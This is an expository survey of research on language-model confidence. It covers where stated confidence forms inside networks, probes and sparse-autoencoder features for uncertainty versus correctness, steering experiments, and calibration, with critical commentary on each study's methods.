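None of these experiments rules out the possibility that the newline stores the answer itself and later layers work out a confidence from it. To address this with *swapping*, the researchers took the newline's activations from a question the model had answered with low confidence and inserted them into one it had answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the second question and its answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence also caused some disruption, but the other swaps had larger effects,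 which moved the stated confidence towards that of the question that supplied the activations.

Finally, the researchers traced the route with *attention blocking*, which cuts specific links through which one position reads information from earlier ones. In these tests they mostly used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and counted how often the stated digit changed.

| Link that the researchers cut | Trials in which the stated confidence changed | Layers with the largest effect |
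|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control | None |
| Newline reading the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| Colon reading the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |

The information thus seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then, some layers later, to the colon. The colon hardly needs the question or the answer, which is strong evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis. But the effects are modest, since even the control changed a tenth of the responses. With the original prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the newline made no difference, perhaps because more than a hundred tokens of instructions offered other routes for the information. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway, but not the only one.

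They found that the newline played the same special role on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in Qwen2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. But in Magistral, adding noise at the newline had no clear effect, apparently because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

These results weaken the strongest version of Podolak and Verma's claim, at least for Gemma. The network holds a confidence estimate that it can report without writing out alternatives. That estimate may just be mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma in the main experiment, and a chain of thought may improve on it.

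### First-order and second-order confidence

Knowing when the network computes its confidence does not tell us what the confidence is based on. Kumaran and colleagues take two accounts of that basis from research on human and animal decisions.

In a *first-order* account, one signal produces both the decision and the confidence in it. If someone judges whether faint dots are moving left or right, the same evidence would determine their choice and how sure they feel. For a language model, stated confidence would be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. In a *second-order* account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision and can draw on other information. It could recognise an error after the answer is complete, which a pure first-order process cannot do.

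If a model repeats an error in every sample, a first-order report would be no better than the spread of the samples for detecting it, but a second-order report might be.

The results from Gemma favour a second-order account. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while a linear probe on the newline's activations explained 38%. The activations at the position just before the answer produce the probabilities for its first token, but steering, patching or noising them did not affect the stated confidence.

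The network drew on more than the token probabilities to state its confidence, but the stated confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the same experiments, it had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, slightly below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

### From confidence to the decision to answer

A model that can assess its answers might use the assessment to decide when to decline a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a test of this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which the researchers converted to four-option multiple choice. They first recorded which option GPT-4o chose and its probability, which they corrected using a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option that let the model decline.

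GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything, a small improvement given how many it declined. Its original confidence predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty, their wording or the availability of relevant documents. Each extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline, and at a confidence of 77% it was equally likely to answer or decline. This threshold surely depends on the prompt, which warned the model that some questions might have no right option, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

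To test whether confidence causes the decision to answer or decline, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it declined 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Most of the effect was associated with a shift in probability from the option to decline to the real answers.

The researchers found a steering direction that controls whether the model declines to answer, but the experiment doesn't isolate confidence as a separate cause. To find the direction, they compared questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with questions where the preference was weak. The direction therefore already included the tendency to decline, so adding it was likely to change how often the model declined.

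In another test, researchers instructed the models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models followed this instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma 3 27B rarely declined until the researchers rephrased the instruction.

In all four models tested, token probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. It seemed to carry information about the model's behavior that had little to do with whether the model was right.

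### Confidence in being right, or readiness to commit?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated this directly. Each model first answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence in that answer. Nothing in these prompts mentioned declining. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would receive it, or to replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well each kind of confidence predicted this decision and how well it predicted correctness:

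gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness.

The first part of the study tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning switched off, each on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Over the eight combinations of model and question set, the median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated in words and 0.02 for calibrated token probabilities. The token probabilities also had higher AUROCs for correctness (0.62 to 0.80) than confidence stated in words (0.53 to 0.65).

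Stated confidence can predict whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if it is an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose a calibrated model states 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% equally often, and commits only to answers above 60%. Its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.76, because some answers with 90% confidence are wrong and some with 30% are right. The 0.24 gap comes entirely from the fixed threshold.

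Kumaran therefore removed from the stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could predict, and tested the remainder. If stated confidence were only a noisy version of the evidence for the answer, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. Kumaran also made the reverse test. These are the median AUROCs over the eight combinations:

| Remaining signal | Later decision | Correctness |
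|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing what token probabilities predict | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probabilities, after removing what stated confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part of stated confidence that is independent of token probabilities still predicts what the model will do, but not whether its answer is right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is largely a report of *commit-readiness*, the model's disposition to stand behind its answer.

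A less dramatic explanation for the pattern in the table is that the model judges its answers partly by how familiar the topic is, even where familiarity is a poor guide to correctness. It would then state high confidence in answers on familiar topics and later commit to them. Its stated confidence would still be an estimate of correctness, though a biased one, and Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Under either explanation, stated confidence is an unreliable guide for a user deciding whether to believe the answer.

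Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B fit both readings. Kumaran trained linear probes on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the offer to decline. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer, scored 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the decision thus seems to form after the model answers, which agrees with the earlier finding that Gemma 3 forms its confidence at that point.

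Kumaran repeated the behavioural test on four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, with four sets of questions. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But token probabilities are a weaker standard in these models, because a model may have settled on its answer during a long chain of reasoning before writing it. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. So the advice to trust token probabilities over stated confidence is sound mainly for models that answer directly.

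### What inflates the number

Stated confidence is also usually too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched the post-trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 for the parts of the network responsible. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers replaced wrong answers with the right ones, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They then measured the model's preference for high numbers, which is the average raw score of six numbers from 70 to 99 minus that of six numbers from 0 to 30. In some cases this preference grew, as one would hope, and in others it hardly changed. In a third group it dropped sharply, so the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

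They used the third group to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the high numbers. A small set of connections accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen, the top 3,000 of 527,743 connections alone reproduced at least 70% of it, and removing the top 3,000 from either model eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

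Zhao and colleagues then altered the ten most important components while the models rated all their answers, not just the ones used in the search. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama.

A calibration error of 0.018 is very low, but the Brier score is a reason for caution. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and for Llama it fell from 0.495 to 0.161 after the same change. A model that was right on 20% of questions and always stated 20% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.16 and a calibration error of zero. The intervention may therefore have lowered all the stated confidences without improving how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

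In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) suggest that a model may need no special mechanism to express certainty. They gave Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched off, short stories in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The pencil is certainly in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but only possibly there if it rules out white alone. The model could express uncertainty through words such as "might", by replying "I don't know", or with a score from 1 to 5, where anything below 5 counted as uncertain. When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when using words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know" and 80% when giving scores.

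The researchers broke down the activity of the middle layers into *features*, units that are easier to interpret than single neurons. The features that pushed the model towards "is" were mostly active in both kinds of story. A small group pushed it towards "might", and these were much more active when the answer was open. Suppressing the 20 strongest of these reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 features specific to certainty left expressions of certainty at 100%. The model therefore seems to express certainty by default, and uncertainty only when a few features trigger it.

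Strengthening those 20 features corrected up to 32 of 34 errors when the model answered in words, and 30 of 82 when it could decline. When the model answered with a score, strengthening them corrected only 1 of 241. In those cases the model already gave "5" an average probability of 95%, which was too high for the features to overcome.

The experiment tested only one small model, and only uncertainty that comes from the story rather than from missing knowledge. The result for confidence scores may also depend on the prompt's wording, which asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question without having it answer first. If the story leaves the pencil's location open, a model that takes "it can't be determined" as the answer could reasonably rate its confidence 5 out of 5.

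## Are correctness and uncertainty represented separately inside the network?

When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Canberra" nine times out of ten has the same semantic confidence as one that answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten, but their activations might differ. If a network has separate signals for uncertainty and correctness, a probe could detect errors that repeated sampling misses. Developers could also change one signal without affecting the other.

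To look for such signals, researchers need a way to divide the activations into meaningful parts. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activation at one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which are often hard to interpret individually. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, much simpler network that translates this list into a longer one. For this model the longer list has 32,768 entries, called *features*, and nearly all of them are zero at any one token. If x is the activation and z is the list of features, the translation and its approximate reversal are

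z = σ(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂) and x ≈ W₂z + b₁.

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b so that the reconstruction stays close to x and uses few features. The function σ sets weak features to zero.

The reconstruction has one term for each active feature. If only two features are active, with strengths of 2 and 0.5, the activation is roughly twice the first feature's direction plus half the second's, plus a fixed offset. Researchers can therefore switch off a feature by subtracting its term and see how the model's answers change.

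Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats them as linear probes without known labels, and notes that nothing guarantees a complete list of features. Failing to find a feature for correctness therefore doesn't prove that the network has no signal for it.

### Sorting features by confidence and correctness

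In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the models about 7,000 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and kept another 7,000 for later checks. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the four answer letters, which ranges from 0 to ln 4, or 1.386 nats. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

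| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reference group | Compared with the reference group to find incorrectness features |
| Uncertain | Compared with the reference group to find uncertainty features | Not used in either comparison |

The researchers used a statistical test to check whether each feature's values tended to be higher in the compared group than in the reference group. They accepted a difference if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They called a feature *pure uncertainty* if it passed only the confidence comparison, *pure incorrectness* if it passed only the correctness comparison, and *confounded* if it passed both.

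They then suppressed features at the last token before the answer and measured the change in accuracy and entropy. They tested up to five features per layer from each group, starting with those that differed most between the compared groups.

| Group | Features in Llama | Features in Gemma | Result of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | One feature alone could lower accuracy by 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
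| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | Almost no change on average |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | A selected subset lowered entropy sharply and raised accuracy slightly |

The uncertainty features whose suppression lowered accuracy the most were in the last layers. Of the 160 uncertainty features that the researchers tested in Llama, 63 could be suppressed one at a time without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together lowered the average entropy by 0.38 nats and hardly changed accuracy.

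Of the 137 incorrectness features tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma the average was −0.01 points.

For the confounded group, the researchers kept only features whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. On the held-out questions, suppressing the 55 of these features in Llama raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 nats. Suppressing the 39 in Gemma raised accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 14 questions, and cut average entropy from 0.529 to 0.278 nats. Suppressing random features chosen by the same rule had almost no effect. Suppressing the selected features also raised accuracy slightly on two other sets of multiple-choice questions.

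Suppressing the confounded features makes the model much more confident but barely more accurate, so a user who relies on its confidence would be worse off without them, even though Patel and colleagues describe them as harmful to the output. If every question had an entropy of 0.205 nats, the model would give its most likely option a probability of about 95% but would be right 63% of the time.

### Could one signal produce all three groups?

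The researchers conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model, but this is hard to establish because they define uncertainty using the probabilities of the answer letters. Any late-layer feature that helps set those probabilities is likely to count as an uncertainty feature. Suppressing it disturbs the choice of letter and lowers accuracy. This is evidence that uncertainty and correctness are dependent, because an uncertainty signal separate from the model's answers could be removed without making them worse.

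The incorrectness features are poor candidates for a separate correctness signal, because classifiers trained on them predicted errors at close to chance. Confounded features did much better. Just three of them from one layer gave an AUROC of 0.787, but the entropy of the output gave 0.805. The features that best predicted errors were therefore also related to uncertainty, and they gave a user no information beyond what the answer probabilities already provide.

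Those three features still filtered questions better than the model's own judgement did. Llama was 81% accurate on the 53% of questions that the classifier rated safest. When the researchers instead offered it "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right. Entropy would probably have worked about as well as the three features, since its AUROC was slightly higher.

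A single uncertainty signal can also produce features that seem to respond to correctness. The comparison between confident right and confident wrong answers is meant to hold confidence constant, but it only keeps it within a range. Suppose a calibrated model has 99% confidence in 500 answers and 90% in another 500, and all 1,000 count as confident. Of the 55 wrong answers, 50 have 90% confidence, compared with 450 of the 945 right ones. A feature that is more active at 90% than at 99% will be more active on wrong answers, even if it responds only to confidence. It will pass both tests and count as confounded if its effect is large enough, and otherwise may count as pure uncertainty.

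This would help explain the results when the researchers split the questions at the median, which puts a wider range of confidence in each group. The number of confounded features grew by a factor of 4.6 in Llama and 2.9 in Gemma. Only about 19 of Llama's 255 pure incorrectness features (7.5%) kept their label, and most of the others became confounded. In Gemma, 16.4% kept it. The researchers reply that they tested suppression on the features found with the stricter cutoff, which should be the clearest examples, but clear examples of an incorrectness signal should at least predict errors.

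Chance may also account for some of the features, because the researchers tested thousands without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features with no connection to correctness, about 500 would pass a 5% threshold, and about 250 of those would differ in the required direction, roughly as many as all the pure incorrectness features in Llama. The label "pure" is also weak, because a feature is called pure when it fails one of the tests, which can happen just because its effect is small or the group has few questions.

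The experiment shows that the two models have many features related to uncertainty, including the features that best predict errors. It gives little support to the idea of a separate signal for correctness.

### Two nearly perpendicular directions

A signal might also be spread over many features, and a probe could then find it more easily than tests on single features could. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe for accuracy and another for stated confidence. They used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with questions on mathematics, general knowledge and popular misconceptions.

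One prompt asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without solving the problem. For both prompts, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%.

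Each probe has a direction, given by the weights it puts on the activations. To compare two directions u and v, researchers use their *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ ÷ (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 in every layer.

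Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, and in a space that large, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. A cosine similarity below 0.04 therefore shows little more than that the two directions are not strongly similar.

Perpendicular probes can measure the same thing. Suppose two numbers in the activations are always equal, and both encode the model's uncertainty. One probe could read the first number and another the second. The probes would make identical predictions even though their cosine similarity is zero.

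Miao and Ungar checked for hidden overlap of this kind by extracting ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. Removing the ten accuracy directions from the activations left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. The directions for one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other, compared with the 100% they would have explained in the example with two equal numbers.

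These checks make substantial overlap unlikely, but the separation may only reflect the known problem that a base model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. When it is, the two probes have different targets and so will usually have different directions. The geometry doesn't explain why the model fails to use its information about accuracy when it states a confidence.

The result also depends on how the researchers define the directions. When they subtracted the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26, about 15 times the typical value for random directions. With a prompt that asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which means the directions pointed strongly away from each other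 and so were not independent.

Miao and Ungar call this change the *reasoning contamination effect* and suggest that solving the problem interferes with assessing confidence. But under the joint prompt, the model was to give its rating first, and they report using activations from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may be enough to change the directions.

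None of this separates accuracy from the spread of the model's answers. If all 50 samples are right, they agree and the spread is zero. If only 25 are right, the other 25 differ from them, so the spread is considerable. A probe could therefore predict the share of right answers quite well by detecting only the spread.

### Steering the stated confidence

Steering gives better evidence that the confidence direction affects what the model reports. Miao and Ungar asked for a confidence rating using 11 versions of the prompt, some cautious and some bold. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. Comparing ratings of the same question keeps its topic and difficulty from affecting the result.

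Adding this direction raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without steering, 99% at the strongest positive setting and 23% at the strongest negative one. Steering had less effect on Qwen2.5-7B, whose average on questions about misconceptions was 60% without steering and between 53% and 64% with it. A direction found on mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on other subjects, and directions from base models changed the stated confidence of their post-trained versions.

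The researchers then used the accuracy probe to decide how much to steer on each question. For example, if the probe predicted 40% accuracy, they chose the steering strength that would on average make the model state 40% confidence. On mathematics problems, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

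The steered model puts the probe's estimate into words, so showing users the probe's number could give much the same benefit. Training the probe also required questions with known answers. A simple probe can predict accuracy before the model answers, which is the useful finding. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that probes gave better-calibrated confidence estimates than the models stated. Its probes did even better with activations from after the model had solved the problem.

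### Directions for correctness differ between datasets

If the network represented correctness along a single direction, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained separate probes on 16 datasets, including trivia, science, mathematics and programming. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe for each dataset was 58% to 76% accurate at predicting whether the model's answer would be right. Most of the probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, and most probes fell close to chance on other datasets. The main exceptions were mathematics and factual questions, where a probe trained on one dataset often worked on another.

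The researchers trained these directions on whether the answers were right, so they are correctness probes, although the title describes them as types of uncertainty. Their failure to transfer could mean that a network has several signals for correctness, or that each probe relies on cues specific to its dataset, such as topics the model knows poorly.

In either case, the same quantity produced nearly perpendicular directions on different datasets. The low similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence therefore isn't enough to show that the network represents them as different quantities.

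Probes that predict the spread of a model's answers transfer better. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, divided the questions into high and low semantic entropy, and trained linear probes to predict the group from the activations at a single token. The models ranged from Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to versions of Llama with 70 billion. The AUROC for predicting high entropy was between 0.70 and 0.95 with activations from the end of the answer, and only slightly lower with activations from the end of the question, before the model had generated anything.

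This is consistent with the hypothesis that a model can predict its own answer distribution from the question alone, but the probe only has to predict whether the spread of answers is high or low. Some of the best results were also easier to get than they look, because one of the four datasets contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe could do well on that dataset just by recognising the form of the question.

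The researchers ran another test that makes such shortcuts less likely. They gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with an added passage containing the answer. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. They had trained the probe only on questions without passages, but its predictions also shifted towards low entropy.

Kossen and colleagues compared their entropy probes, which were trained without correct answers, with probes trained to predict whether the answer was right. On familiar datasets, the two kinds of probe were about equally good at detecting errors. On a dataset left out of training, the entropy probes were better for every model, with an average AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher.

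Like Yona and colleagues, the researchers suggest that correctness is harder to read because it also depends on the world. The result is consistent with the network having a fairly general signal for the spread and only local clues to correctness. But the researchers did not compare the directions of the two kinds of probe, so the signals may overlap.

### Popular misconceptions as a test case

A separate signal for correctness would be most useful when a model is confidently wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has an internal signal that the answer is wrong. They tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They gave each model a question with a right or wrong answer and trained a probe to classify the answer as right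 or wrong.

The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on new questions. For four of the models, the researchers also tested methods based on the output. Asking the model whether the answer was true had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64, and semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60. Asking the model is the fairer comparison with the probes, because semantic entropy is normally used to describe the model's own answers to a question rather than a single answer supplied by someone else.

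The signal had a simple structure. The probes worked best when the researchers reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions chosen for their relation to correctness. In that space, they could classify an answer about as well by checking whether its activations were closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones.

The direction also affected what the models wrote. Steering Qwen2-7B along it changed the error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions changed it by less than one point. The effect is modest, but it shows that the probe found a pattern the network uses.

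The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B, asking whether the answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets, and using the activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. Kumaran found something similar in Gemma 4 31B on factual multiple-choice questions, where the correctness probe did only about as well as token probabilities and stated confidence combined. In these cases, there was no evidence that the activations contained information about correctness that was missing from the outputs.

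A probe trained on TruthfulQA also transferred badly. Its average AUROC on three other datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five post-trained models, but hardly helped in three older base models. TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions, so the probe may have learned to detect claims that people often repeat but careful writers reject. The researchers ruled out answer length and exact wording as shortcuts, but their checks would not rule out this one.

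Tan and colleagues' classifiers separated self-consistent errors from right answers fairly well, which suggests that a correctness signal also exists for a model's own answers. But the team sampled answers at a low temperature, so the classifiers may have detected uncertainty that the samples didn't show. Researchers could test this by matching right and wrong answers on their probabilities at temperature 1 and checking whether a probe still separates them.

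### More than one signal for uncertainty

A network can also have a very clear signal for one source of uncertainty that hardly helps identify errors. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) describes a test on diffusion language models, which build a reply by refining many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. A detector trained on the activations separated damaged inputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.986. On damaged inputs, the same score ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.548. A model can still answer correctly when the damage doesn't affect the relevant part of the text.

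In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for uncertainty without using correctness labels. They estimated which changes to the activations would make a model more likely to use words that express doubt, and which would make it more likely to use words that express certainty. They then subtracted the changes for certainty words from those for doubt words, which gave one direction each for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

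They measured how strongly the activations pointed in these directions when the model finished its reasoning, and multiplied this by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole chain of thought. They tested three reasoning models on four sets of questions. Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning, so length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686. The table therefore gives AUROCs for comparisons among replies of similar length, where length had an AUROC of only 0.524.

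| Model | Token entropy alone | Doubt directions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral Small | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

In all three models, combining the doubt directions with token entropy predicted errors better than using either alone, so the directions contain information about errors that token entropy misses. In Magistral, the directions alone predicted errors better than token entropy did. Steering along them could make a model hesitate over simple questions, which shows that they influence its replies.

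These results suggest that a network may have several partly independent signals for uncertainty, each somewhat related to correctness, but no general signal for correctness itself. This differs from the division that Patel and colleagues proposed. The doubt directions and the token entropy both measure uncertainty, and neither used an answer key, yet both ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance.

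### One variable for both the choice and the confidence

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler possibility, that one internal variable determines both the choice and the confidence in it. The paper used *statistical decision confidence*, a theory from neuroscience that is a precise form of this first-order account.

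Suppose a model must judge which of two patches has the higher contrast. Let Δ be the true difference, positive if the right-hand patch is higher, and let the internal variable be

d = Δ + noise.

The model chooses the right-hand patch if d is positive and the left-hand one if it is negative. Its confidence depends on the size of d, whatever the sign. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the theory predicts these averages:

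| True difference | Accuracy | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the task gets easier, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. When the true difference is 2, for example, noise must push d past zero to cause an error, and it will rarely push d much further, so confidence in the wrong answer is usually low. On a graph of confidence against ease, the lines for right and wrong answers start at the same point and then separate, a pattern researchers call a *folded X*. This pattern is a demanding test because a score can be well calibrated and predict errors without producing it.

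The researchers estimated d as the difference between the network's raw scores for the two possible answers. A network always produces the same scores for the same image, so they created the noise by varying irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of objects, while keeping the true difference fixed. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash on judgements of contrast, size and shape.

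The folded X appeared in every combination of model and task except two. Confidence in Gemma 3's wrong answers on contrast stayed flat instead of falling, and Gemma 4's size judgements were close to chance, so the researchers left them out. Among images with the same true difference, answers were also more likely to be right when the gap between the scores was larger.

The researchers also tested memory by asking which of two cities has the larger population, using 50,000 pairs. This test is closer to the factual questions in the rest of this research. Qwen2.5 was right only 62% of the time, and the true ratio of the populations only weakly predicted its choices. The folded X still appeared, and it was clearer in Gemma 3. When the model chose the smaller city despite a large difference in population, its preference for that city tended to be weak.

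Here, the model's choice and its uncertainty come from the same quantity, d. The model needs no separate signal for correctness, because the size of d determines its chance of being right. But as with any first-order signal, the model cannot use d to detect an error after it has chosen.

The researchers also let Qwen2.5 withdraw its contrast judgements, and told it to do so unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7% of them, and 99.95% of those it kept were right. Its decisions closely followed the score gap, and a simple cutoff on that gap would have matched 91.6% of them. But the answers it withdrew were right 91% of the time, so its standard was far stricter than instructed. The score gap can rank answers correctly even when the model uses a badly chosen threshold.

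The folded X did not appear on harder visual questions about blurred scenes. Answers with a larger gap between the scores were still more likely to be right, but on wrong answers the gap stayed the same or grew as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this doesn't refute the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what value d should have. Their objection is fair, but it also means the theory makes testable predictions mainly for simple tasks.

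The tests don't rule out other signals in the same network, because they concern only the raw scores for the answers. Stated confidence draws on more than those scores, as the experiments on Gemma's cached confidence showed. The size of d might measure the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of being right. To distinguish these, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

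A popular misconception creates a different problem for a single variable. If the training text favours Sydney over Canberra as Australia's capital, d will be far from zero on the wrong side. Only a second signal, like the one Cho and colleagues report on TruthfulQA, could then indicate that the answer is false.

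## Can a model learn the limits of its knowledge without learning more facts?

If a model answers that Australia's capital is Sydney, training could teach it that the capital is Canberra or teach it to have little confidence in Sydney. To show that these are separate kinds of learning, researchers need a method that improves calibration or discrimination while accuracy stays about the same.

Changing one number, the temperature, can be enough to calibrate a model on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, examined a model that Anthropic had post-trained on human preferences, a step that often harms calibration. Its probabilities for the answer letters were badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. If one of two options had a probability of 99%, the new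 temperature would lower it to 86%. The top option stays the same, so accuracy can't change. With two options, the ranking of questions by confidence can't change either, so raising the temperature improves calibration but not discrimination.

### Asking a model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They sampled an answer from a model, put it into a new prompt with the question, and asked the model whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". In another version, the prompt also listed five answers sampled from the same model. If the question was who was the third president of the United States and the proposed answer was "James Monroe", the five samples might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington.

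"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models can judge their own answers in trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True), or probability of being correct, above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model other answers it had sampled for the same question clearly improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with long solutions.

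Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC, so the model could already rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct and mostly needed to learn which probabilities to assign. Twenty examples could hardly have taught it the facts behind thousands of other questions.

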